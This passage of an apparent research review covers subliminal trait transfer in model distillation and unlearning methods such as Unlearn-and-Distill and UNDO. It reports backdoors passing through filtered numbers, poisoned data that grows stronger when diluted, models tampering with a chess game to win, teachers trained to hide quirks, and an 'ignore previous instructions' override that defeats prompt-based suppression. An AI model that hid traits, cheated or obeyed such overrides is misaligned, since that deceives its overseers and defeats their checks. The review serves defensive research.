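On this account, the vector has effects that concern animals and accidental effects on number sequences. The filter removes any text about animals but leaves the accidental effects. A student with the same weights can imitate them by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for animals. In a different model, the same preference would have different accidental effects, so that model would learn little from the numbers. The account also predicts which traits fail to transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs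 did not make a Qwen model prefer those animals, and none of the four preferences passed to a student.

Liu and colleagues studied how such a small signal builds up. They scored each number sequence by its preference gap, its log probability under the animal prompt minus its average log probability under neutral prompts. A sequence that is 20 per cent more likely under the animal prompt has a gap of ln 1.2, or about 0.18. The average gap over everything the teacher writes equals a KL divergence, so it is positive whenever the prompt changes the numbers at all.

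A single sequence's gap only weakly predicted the effect of training on it (correlations between 0.05 and 0.27). When Liu and colleagues instead sorted the sequences into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's drift towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. Each sequence has little effect, but thousands of small effects in the same direction add up while the noise cancels out. Kitkana and Arora found the same pattern in the digit classifier.

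These three explanations are mostly compatible, since they concern where the signal is, what the student learns from it and how it accumulates. The steering vector explanation is the least complete, because Blank and colleagues could not fully reproduce the effect with a single vector even for cats, and one vector poorly captures how skills transfer.

### Skills, triggers and cheating

One sentence of prompting is enough to give a model a liking for owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits that are harder to produce, again with Qwen models and filtered data.

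| Trait | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% (original model) |
| Answering in French when the prompt has a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% (prompts with male names) |
| Trying to cheat in a game of chess | nearly 100% | 58.3% | 10.9% (original model) |

The letter-counting student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and the other two students trained on numbers. The French behaviour is a backdoor triggered by a female name. The student learned this connection without seeing a name or a word of French. In the chess test, the model faces an engine it can beat only by tampering with the game, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students of ordinary teachers, or of teachers steered with random vectors, tried to tamper in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

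Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill that no model could have had beforehand. They built a tiny neural network with random weights and trained the teacher to predict its four outputs from its four inputs. They then trained the student on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the tiny network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for the best linear formula. A steering vector optimised for the task matched the student on ordinary test inputs, but on inputs halfway between the whole numbers used in training it explained only 11 per cent, compared with the student's 29 per cent.

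Training the student on sampled text instead of soft labels weakens subliminal transfer of complicated traits but does not reliably prevent it. With sampled text, the student learned to answer with four numbers but predicted them no better than a constant guess. The French backdoor did pass through sampled numbers, but this took 4.5 million sequences rather than 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17 per cent.

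These experiments show that such transfer is possible, but they don't show that it's common. Dubiński and colleagues strengthened it in ways a developer normally wouldn't, such as training only certain layers and, for the backdoor, keeping the half of the data most characteristic of the teacher. They also note that real distillation data is larger and more varied, which could make transfer stronger, but they did not test this.

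### How well the effect reproduces

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments, so later researchers have worked with open models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, September 2026) repeated the animal experiment, extended it to actors and politicians, and added a task with chess moves.

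Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the main result on a Qwen model. In the most striking case, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. But students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in a Ministral model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers could not explain why Ministral differed.

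Results vary similarly in other tests. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a bias towards a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions transferred in seven of eight models, but the shifts ranged from less than 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' Qwen students named owls 31 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points between runs.

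Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that much of the effect comes from the method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also failed to transfer a preference with full fine-tuning. Other experimenters have since produced the effect at every rank and under full fine-tuning with suitable training settings, so "artifact" seems too strong. Still, distillation usually trains all the weights, and the failures with full fine-tuning give some reason to expect weaker transfer there than in the headline experiments.

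They also found that how often a trait shows up can depend on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves 50 per cent of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, it named them 13 per cent of the time, close to the original model's 9 per cent. The ordinary system prompt had become something like a trigger, so a developer who tests under one prompt and deploys under another could miss a trait completely.

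The strength of the effect also depends on the type of data. Li and colleagues had a teacher model that preferred cats answer different kinds of prompt. The student preferred cats 90.8 per cent of the time when the prompts were random numbers, 63.1 per cent when they were gibberish and 34.3 per cent when they were medical questions. Medical questions, the closest of these to normal distillation data, weakened the effect considerably, but the student still preferred cats at about ten times the unbiased rate.

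### Why inspecting the data is not enough

Better tools than a keyword filter can also miss the signal. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences generated by a panda-loving teacher from control sequences. It scored 0.53 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A stronger detector might do better, particularly with access to the teacher, but the developer would need to know which trait to look for. Rewriting the data isn't dependable either, since Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which traits survived paraphrasing.

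Long and Paulo (2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They generated lists of truly random numbers and calculated which ones would push a particular model towards a chosen favourite animal. They then trained the model on the same lists but left selected numbers out of the loss, and its favourite animal changed. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of the same recipe. This work is preliminary, but it suggests that the effect of a text depends on the model that trains on it, so there may be nothing in the text itself for an inspector to find.

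Testing the data in portions can miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that a dataset with little effect alone could still create a backdoor when mixed with clean examples. In one case, a model trained only on examples of cheating at programming tasks gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, much like the untrained model. When those examples made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the rate rose to 16 per cent under the system prompt that accompanied the cheating. The clean examples taught the model to associate the behaviour with that prompt rather than with the task in general. The researchers found the same effect with backdoors that transferred subliminally.

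Inspection can therefore show that the distillation data contains no explicit examples of a disposition, but not that the student won't acquire it. The student's starting weights are better evidence of whether it will. Liu and colleagues trained students on number sequences from teachers with a preference for owls in three model families. To make transfer between families as likely as possible, they used each student's original model to select the quarter of the sequences with the highest preference gaps.

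| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The rates are high only when the teacher and student come from the same model. The rate of malicious answers was 45.2 per cent from Qwen to Qwen, 8.2 per cent from Gemma to Gemma and below 1 per cent in every other pairing, including Llama to Llama. Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that an Nvidia model did not get better at counting letters when trained on the Qwen teacher's answers, although it learned the skill easily from direct examples.

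A student with newly initialized weights or from an unrelated model family is therefore safer than a copy of the teacher. A small model made by pruning its teacher, like Mistral AI's, still counts as related because it keeps many of the teacher's weights.

To keep traits from transferring, the student's output layer may also have to be unrelated to the teacher's. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Through Noise* that digit classifiers could transfer their ability even when the student's inner layers started from new random weights or had a different design, as long as the output layers were compatible. Li and colleagues saw no transfer with different starting weights, presumably because the teacher's and student's output layers differed too. It is unclear whether this extends to language models, but a developer who wants a fresh student has a reason not to save time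 by copying the teacher's output layer.

Starting the student from a model unrelated to the teacher also does not protect against traits that are visible in the data. Liu and colleagues mention a case in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents' actions. These records contain many choices that a student can imitate, and a filter may miss some of the bad ones.

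### Deception and other broad dispositions

Some developers would like distillation to remove traits much broader than a preference, such as a tendency to deceive. There is little direct evidence on whether this works. In the experiments above, students that shared the teacher's weights could learn from it to give malicious answers and cheat at chess, but none of the experiments tested a teacher that deceives strategically.

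Dubiński and colleagues had in mind models that behave well in most settings but cheat wherever they can game a score, and models with a secret loyalty that promote some person's or government's interests when they can do so unnoticed. These dispositions are hard to elicit and measure reliably, so the researchers used letter counting, French and chess as substitutes. They speculate, but have not shown, that scheming or secret loyalties could transfer in the same way.

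The known methods for blocking transfer are also of limited help with deception. Kitkana and Arora stopped transfer by removing one direction from each training step, but they needed labelled digits to calculate that direction. Liu and colleagues penalised drift along the direction of a chosen trait, which reduced malicious answers in Qwen students from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent with almost no loss of performance on the main task, but they needed a prompt that produced the trait. A developer who can't make the teacher deceive on demand has no obvious way to find the direction. A more general method needs no such information. It keeps the student close to the original model early in training and then gradually relaxes this constraint, but in Kitkana and Arora's test it only reduced accuracy on digits from 55 to 49 per cent.

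What a student with fresh weights would inherit is speculative. It would avoid most subliminal transmission, but if a deceptive teacher slants its answers on many ordinary subjects, the student would probably learn to do the same. If the teacher deceives only in rare situations that the data doesn't cover, the student has a better chance of avoiding the disposition, as it would with a backdoor. The student might also learn to deceive from human text in the data, whatever the teacher does.

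## Suppressing a capability in the teacher, then distilling into fresh weights

A student with fresh weights avoids most of the traits that pass through unrelated data, but it still learns whatever the teacher's predictions reveal. Filtering the inputs doesn't change those predictions. Lee and colleagues instead changed the teacher, in a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress the unwanted capability, then distilled the teacher into a student with fresh weights.

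Distillation takes far more compute than suppressing the capability in the teacher. A developer could skip distillation if an unlearning method removed the capability from the teacher instead of only suppressing it, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that training on outputs cannot do this. Their bilingual model matched the outputs of an English-only oracle and still relearned Korean quickly.

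### The oracle-matching experiment

The experiment covered languages and arithmetic, using scaled-down versions of Google's Gemma 2. The reference model starts with both the wanted and the unwanted capability.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
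| Reference model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | About 100 million tokens of English and all four operations |
| Oracle's training data | 1 billion tokens of English | About 100 million tokens of English, addition and subtraction |
| Data for relearning | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |

The arithmetic was simple, with multiplication only up to 20 × 20. Some problems were equations and others were short stories about marbles or cookies.

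Lee and colleagues also trained a student with fresh weights to match the oracle's soft labels on the same data as the reference model, including the Korean or the multiplication. The student matched the oracle's outputs as closely as the reference model did. But under the relearning attack, the student learned the missing capability about as slowly as the oracle, while the reference model quickly recovered it. This held at every learning rate they tried.

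In the language setting, half of the fresh student's distillation data was Korean text, but the student learned little Korean because its labels came from a teacher whose Korean had been suppressed. In the experiments on filtered data, by contrast, a teacher that still had a capability could pass it on even through unrelated inputs.

A model with only two weights shows how identical outputs can hide a difference in how fast a model relearns. Suppose that $b$ measures how well the inner layers compute a skill, $a$ measures how much the output uses that computation, and the output is $ab$. A relearning attack trains the output towards 1. With a squared-error loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$ and a step size of 0.1, each step changes the weights by

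$$\Delta a = 0.1\,(1-ab)\,b, \qquad \Delta b = 0.1\,(1-ab)\,a$$

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Output before the attack | Steps to reach an output of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Fresh | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 48 |

Neither model shows the skill before the attack. But the suppressed model still has a large $b$, so the slope for $a$ is steep and training only has to reconnect the output. The fresh model has to grow both $a$ and $b$ from almost zero, and each grows slowly while the other is small.

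Bruce Lee, the lead author, gives much the same explanation in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account of the project. In Lee's view, networks learn weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many behaviours at once, so fine-tuning on outputs leaves most of the structure in place. Lee notes that experiments consistently support this explanation but that it has no formal proof.

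### Three ways to suppress the teacher

A developer who had an oracle would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues also tested three unlearning methods that only approximate an oracle. Each method uses a loss with one term for the forget set and one for the retain set.

**Gradient difference (GradDiff)** reverses ordinary training on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

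Both terms are cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability), using the probability the model gives to each actual next token. Minimising the loss makes the model worse at predicting Korean while keeping it good at English. The forget term has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing the probability of the correct Korean token towards zero.

**Maximum entropy (MaxEnt)** trains the model to be uncertain:

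$$\mathcal{L} = L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the KL divergence between the model's prediction on forget-set text and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. It reaches zero when the model gives every token the same probability, so this method has a natural stopping point.

**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** changes the model's internal activations instead of its outputs. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the loss in a form equivalent to

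$$\mathcal{L} = \|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \beta\,\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

where $h_\theta$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is the same activation in the original model, and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets. The vector $u$ has length 1 and points in a random direction. On forget-set text, training pushes the activation towards this meaningless vector, whose length is $c$, and the later layers then have nothing sensible to work with. On retain-set text, training keeps the activation where it was, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. For Korean, Lee and colleagues used a $c$ of 6.5 and a $\beta$ of 1,200 and applied the loss in the middle layers.

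The methods differed a good deal in how cleanly they worked:

| Teacher | English loss | Korean loss | Accuracy, addition and subtraction | Accuracy, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| GradDiff | 5.08 | 35.13 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| MaxEnt | 4.99 | 12.38 | 79.5% | 1.3% |
| RMU | 5.46 | 7.27 | 61.5% | 6.8% |

The RMU row gives language results at the lowest learning rate in the sweep. Higher rates damaged Korean more, but they also damaged English, raising its loss to as much as 9.85. For GradDiff in the arithmetic setting, a small increase in learning rate, from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 83 to 1.5 per cent.

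Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.45. The MaxEnt teacher's loss on Korean was 12.38, so it was close to guessing uniformly. GradDiff's loss of 35 is far worse than guessing. It corresponds to giving a typical correct token a probability below one in a quadrillion, which a model can only do if it can still identify the correct token.

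The KL loss largely prevents a GradDiff teacher from teaching Korean in reverse, with the least likely token as the right answer. It weights each token by the teacher's probability, so tokens with almost no probability barely affect the student. Addie Foote has said that the team kept the temperature at 1. A higher temperature would make tiny probabilities count for more, as in Hinton's example of handwritten 2s, so it might be a poor choice for this kind of teacher.

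### Relearning after distillation

Lee and colleagues then distilled each suppressed teacher into a student of the same design with fresh weights. They used the reference model's pretraining data, including the Korean and multiplication data, and trained for as many steps as pretraining had taken. Only the unlearning step needed labelled examples, which amounted to less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.

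With three methods and two settings, they had six pairs of models to attack. They compared each pair with the data-filtered model, the oracle from the earlier experiment.

| Model | Data that needs labels | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned only | Under 0.01% | Fast in all six cases |
| Unlearned, then distilled | Under 0.01% | Slower in all six, and close to the data-filtered model in some |
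| Data-filtered | All of it | Slow |

The attack was slow, but it did not fail. Lee has said that even the oracle, which had never seen multiplication or division before, reached 50 per cent on both under this attack. It would be unreasonable to expect a distilled student to resist the attack better than the oracle. The student's improvement over the unlearned model also appeared when the team averaged over learning rates instead of taking the attacker's best one, so it did not depend on a few lucky attacks.

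These students were small and the same size as their teachers. Commercial distillation usually produces a student smaller than its teacher, and the results do not show whether a capability would be as easy to suppress in a much larger teacher.

Lee tentatively explains why the hidden capability does not transfer to the student. A fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, and neural networks mostly interpolate between the examples they have seen. If the outputs show only permitted behaviour, the student learns that behaviour and would have to extrapolate to produce anything else. Lee thinks the same might apply to a deceptive teacher, whose student would learn the behaviour the teacher fakes.

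This explanation depends heavily on the teacher's outputs containing no other information. The student trained on one photograph of a city still learned about pandas from its teacher's soft labels. Distilling from a suppressed teacher is therefore safe only if the suppression also removes traces of the capability from the small probabilities in the teacher's outputs.

Companies typically distil a base model first and then post-train the smaller model into an assistant. A developer who works in that order has to suppress the capability in the base model, before post-training. Refusals learned in post-training would come too late. They would also be a poor substitute, because a refusal often affects only the first few tokens of an answer, and the teacher would still predict the next word correctly on ordinary web text about the hazardous subject.

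### When the suppression is too weak

RMU on arithmetic was the weakest of the six results. The distilled student still relearned more slowly than the unlearned teacher, but the improvement was much smaller than for the other methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the teacher, which kept only 62 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and still got 6.8 per cent of multiplication and division problems right.

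Accuracy counts only the teacher's top answer, so a teacher with a forget accuracy of 6.8 per cent may still give correct answers substantial probability. In an invented example, a teacher given "7 × 8 =" assigns 40 per cent probability to a meaningless token and 25 per cent to 56. The test marks this as wrong, but a student trained on the soft label learns that 56 is a likely answer, and training on thousands of such problems pushes it to learn multiplication. A developer can easily check for this problem by measuring the average probability of the correct answer as well as the accuracy.

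The explanation is plausible but rests on one case. The RMU teacher was worse than the MaxEnt teacher at both the skills to keep and the skills to remove, and Lee and colleagues did not distil RMU teachers of different strengths to see which difference mattered.

They also report a failure with TinyStories. They trained a small teacher to forget how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into a small student, but the student was vulnerable to relearning. They add that a model trained without a teacher, on data with the tree stories filtered out, would not have had this problem.

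They have not published figures for this, but the likely cause is that "tree" is a plausible next word in many stories that are not about trees, which also made filtering fail on the same collection. Those stories may be in the retain set, so unlearning on the forget set does not necessarily lower the probability of "tree" in them.

A developer therefore has to test the suppressed teacher on retained text too. The check for shared contexts, which sums the probability of outputs that reveal the capability over the retained data, works equally well on a teacher after unlearning. If those probabilities have not fallen to about the level of a model that lacks the capability, distillation will probably transfer some of it to the student.

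### Is this data filtering by another route?

Fabien Roger, who has also worked on unlearning, questioned whether suppressing the teacher does anything that filtering the distillation data would not. Roger's understanding of RMU is that the model produces noise if the text looks harmful and otherwise behaves as it did before. If so, the student's target at each position is roughly

$$p_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \begin{cases} \text{noise} & \text{if } x \text{ looks harmful} \\ p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

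and the unlearned teacher contains a hidden classifier that sorts the data. A developer could train an explicit classifier on the same few labelled examples, skip whatever it flags, and distil the original teacher on the rest. The main advantage of RMU would then be that one model does both jobs, which might halve the cost. Roger suggested that there are better ways to save that compute.

Foote replied that the student learns from the teacher's predictions, so training on a harmless sentence can still pass on a fact about a data centre if the teacher is unchanged. On this view, the right comparison for Unlearn-and-Distill is filtering followed by ordinary pretraining, which has no teacher to pass anything on. Foote guessed that the noise on harmful text is much as Roger describes, but that small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text also matter.

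Lee and Foote also argued that the procedure has practical advantages:

- **Labels.** Lee pointed out that unlearning needs labels for a tiny part of the data, whereas filtering has to classify all of it. Roger answered that a classifier can also learn from a small labelled set and then label the rest automatically, which seems right.
- **Repeated attempts.** Foote noted that a developer can keep trying until the teacher behaves well and only then pay for distillation. With filtering and pretraining, the result is visible only at the end. Roger replied that good behaviour on test questions does not show what the teacher predicts on the relevant pretraining text. The tree stories support Roger here.
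- **Combinations.** A harmful capability can arise from several pieces of harmless data, none of which a classifier would flag. Unlearning can target the capability once it has appeared. This is a real advantage in principle, though it helps only if the suppression reaches the predictions on those harmless pieces.

The main disagreement is about how unlearning affects predictions on harmless text. Roger was only about 60 per cent confident, and Foote said the team had run no experiment on the question.

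Some evidence supports Roger's picture of RMU. The second term of the RMU loss trains the model to keep its activations on retained text unchanged. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) also describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, it distorts its internal state at every later token of the prompt. But the small models in Lee and colleagues' experiments do not fit this picture well. RMU raised their loss on English by at least half a point and cut their accuracy on addition and subtraction by 26 percentage points, so it clearly affected far more than their performance on the forget set.

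The answer may also differ between methods. In their language and arithmetic experiments, Lee and colleagues used the actual next token for the retain term in GradDiff and MaxEnt. If the retain set contains a sentence that puts the data centre in Z, this term raises the probability of Z and lowers that of Y, which reduces the leak. RMU's retain term instead preserves the original model's state, including any leak in it, so one would expect RMU teachers to leak more. The arithmetic result agrees with this, but the poor suppression also explains it.

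So far the results don't show which view is right. Distillation worked on Korean and failed on TinyStories, whether the team filtered the data or suppressed the capability in the teacher. This is what we would expect if Roger is right, but Foote could say that the unlearning of trees was too weak.

An experiment could settle the matter by distilling three students with fresh weights. It would first find where the hidden classifier has fired, by comparing the original teacher with the unlearned one at every position in the data and flagging the positions where the KL divergence between them exceeds some threshold.

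| Student | Labels at flagged positions | Labels at all other positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn-and-Distill | Unlearned teacher | Unlearned teacher |
| Mixed | Unlearned teacher | Original teacher |
| Filtered | None | Original teacher |

The Unlearn-and-Distill and mixed students differ only in the small changes at unflagged positions. If they relearn the capability equally slowly, those changes do not matter, and Roger is right that the method amounts to filtering. If the mixed student relearns much faster, Foote is right. Comparing the mixed and filtered students tests another question Roger raised, whether training on noise itself makes a model harder to attack. If it does, developers could use GradDiff or MaxEnt losses on harmful text during pretraining, without distillation.

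The experiment would need a setting such as arithmetic or TinyStories, because all three students would probably resist relearning Korean. It would also need several thresholds, because a very low one flags nearly every position and makes the first two students identical regardless of who is right.

### Whether fine-tuning alone could be enough

There does not seem to be a direct replication of Unlearn-and-Distill yet, but related work bears on both halves of it.

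Lee concludes that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible for ordinary networks. In *Bitter Lessons*, Lee argues that truly removing a capability means rebuilding the structure that supports it, which takes more compute the more has to change. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, with experiments that applied the same unlearning methods to models that had learned the same data in different orders. The models diverged within a few steps, and recently learned material was slower to unlearn. An unlearning method that ignores a model's training history therefore cannot guarantee the same result as retraining without the data. A developer has to measure how well the suppression worked on the particular teacher, and cannot assume that a method that worked on another teacher will work on this one.

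Some newer methods do make fine-tuning more robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a component called MCU to RMU and to another unlearning loss. On hazardous biology, cybersecurity and a set of facts about years, models trained with MCU recovered less of the removed knowledge under attack than models trained with either loss alone, and they lost little general ability. This is evidence against Lee's strongest claim, that no such method will work. But RMU resists these attacks so poorly that improving on it is an easy standard to meet, and only a comparison with an oracle would show that the knowledge was absent.

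A prompt can also suppress a capability in the teacher. *DUET* (2026) puts an instruction before the teacher's input, then trains the model to behave the same way without it. The instruction alone cut the teacher's score on 500 questions about Harry Potter from 40.0 to 4.5, but adding a prompt to ignore previous instructions raised it to 37.6. The distilled model resisted this attack better because it had no instruction to override. However, the attack is weaker than fine-tuning, and resisting it does not show that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

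### Suppression when the student shares the teacher's weights

All of this assumes a student with fresh weights. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) show in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that the outcome can differ when teacher and student come from the same model. Their teachers were 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a hidden quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been further trained not to admit it.

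Prasanna and colleagues distilled each teacher into the original Llama model on answers to ordinary chat prompts, keeping the twenty most likely tokens of each soft label. They then asked teachers and students about their quirks under three system prompts:

| System prompt | Teachers that confessed | Students that confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description of the model | 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7% | 40% |
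| Direct question about hidden behaviour | 22% | 65% |

These figures are averages over the 14 quirks, and the students' figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint of each training run. But the students' confessions were not just false positives, because when the teacher had no quirk, the student's confession rate under the most direct prompt was at most 1.5 per cent for 12 of the 14 quirks.

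The students learned the hidden quirk more readily than the habit of hiding it. For some quirks, the confession rate rose early in training and then fell, which suggests the student learned the quirk first and the concealment later. Removing every training example that showed the quirk made no significant difference, even though Prasanna and colleagues used sampled text for that test to avoid leaks through soft labels.

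This is almost the reverse of what Lee and colleagues found, where the student inherited the suppression but not the capability. The starting weights probably explain much of the difference. Most of the increase in confessions disappeared when the student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that did not share the teacher's base model, although that student was also much smaller. Concealing a quirk is also different from suppressing a skill like multiplication, so we shouldn't expect the figures to carry over. The risk is similar, though, because a developer who suppresses a capability and then distils into a close relative of the teacher might get a student that has the capability but less of the suppression.

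Prasanna and colleagues found two measures that could help a developer who can't avoid using a student related to the teacher. The measures reduced the transfer of a hidden animal preference while keeping the intended gains in mathematics from the teacher. One was to train for more passes over fewer distinct examples. The other was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt already accounts for the unwanted trait, so training does less to instill it in the student. They tested these measures on a preference, which is much simpler than a body of hazardous knowledge.

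## Starting the student from damaged weights to save compute

Distilling into fresh weights is expensive. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it took as many training steps as pretraining. Starting the student from the teacher's own weights would be far cheaper, but those weights still contain the suppressed capability. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a compromise, in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher. They call it UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs:

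1. **Unlearn.** Suppress the unwanted capability with an ordinary unlearning method. The suppressed model is the teacher.
2. **Noise.** Copy the teacher, shrink the copy's weights and add random noise to them. This damages everything the copy can do.
3. **Distil.** Train the damaged copy on the teacher's soft labels until its permitted abilities return.

Distillation should repair only the capabilities that the teacher displays. If the teacher's Korean is suppressed, training the student to match it should rebuild the student's English but not its Korean.

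### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. $N$ is a set of random weights from Xavier initialisation, a standard recipe for starting a new network. It draws each weight in a matrix from a range that depends on the size of the matrix. For a matrix of 320 by 1,280, as in the smaller of Lee and colleagues' models, the range is about −0.061 to 0.061.

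Take a single weight of 0.05 and a random draw of −0.04:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Shrunken weight | Noise | Damaged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.0008 | 0.0392 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.0024 | 0.0176 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.02 | −0.024 | −0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

When $\alpha$ is 0, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. When both settings are 1, only the random draw remains, which is ordinary random initialisation.

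Lee and colleagues mostly used a $\beta$ of 0.1, so most of the damage came from shrinking. This is a little surprising, because shrinking every weight by the same factor preserves the pattern among them. The two-weight model from the previous section, in which suppression disconnects the output ($a = 0$) but leaves the inner computation intact ($b = 1$), suggests why it can still help. Shrinking reduces $b$, and distillation does not restore it, because teacher and student both already give an output of 0. The same relearning attack now takes longer:

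| Starting point | $a$ | $b$ | Steps to reach an output of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, no damage | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| $\alpha = 0.2$, no noise | 0 | 0.8 | 9 |
| $\alpha = 0.6$, no noise | 0 | 0.4 | 17 |
| $\alpha = 0.8$, no noise | 0 | 0.2 | 24 |
| Fresh weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 48 |

In real networks, unlike in this model, the computation behind $b$ may also serve permitted skills. Distilling those skills can then rebuild it.

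A damaged copy might also pick up hidden traits from its teacher's outputs, as students that share their teacher's starting weights do. At an $\alpha$ of 0.2, it still keeps four-fifths of every weight. Lee and colleagues tested only relearning attacks, which would not detect such traits.

### How robustness and cost rise with the damage

For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues used teachers suppressed with MaxEnt, which trains a model to be uncertain on forget-set text. They tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8. They stopped distillation when the student reached 95 per cent of the teacher's performance on the retain set or after one epoch (a single pass through the pretraining data), whichever came first.

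They scored each student's robustness by placing it between the unlearned model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $P$ is performance on the unwanted capability under the relearning attack. Suppose that after the attack the unlearned model solves 80 per cent of multiplication problems, the filtered model 50 per cent and the UNDO student 65 per cent. The student's score is then (65 − 80)/(50 − 80), or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean the attack works no better on the student than on the filtered model, which was never trained on multiplication.

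Robustness and compute both rose with $\alpha$. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 already slowed relearning noticeably. For multiplication and division, robustness improved meaningfully only when $\alpha$ was at least 0.55. One possible reason is that multiplication shares more computation with addition than Korean does with English, so the repair restores more of the multiplication ability, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

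UNDO at its strongest setting matched the robustness of the filtered model with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute, and only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data needed labels. The compute saving is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. A training step usually takes about three times as much compute as running the model, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. On that estimate, 60 to 80 per cent of the steps would use 80 to 107 per cent of the compute. Filtering also takes extra work, however, since someone has to classify the whole pretraining corpus.

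The noise scale $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$. Lee and colleagues combined four values of $\alpha$ with values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1. Full-strength noise helped when $\alpha$ was only 0.1, but at most other settings $\beta$ made little difference, and smaller values often worked at least as well as 1. The compute needed for the repair also depended mainly on $\alpha$. The team also briefly tried spreading the damage over several rounds of noise and distillation, but distillation was faster when the same total noise was added all at once.

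Slower relearning does not prove that a capability has been removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that rescaling some of a model's weights can change how fast it relearns without changing its outputs.

### Rival methods

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with three other methods that aim for more robust unlearning.

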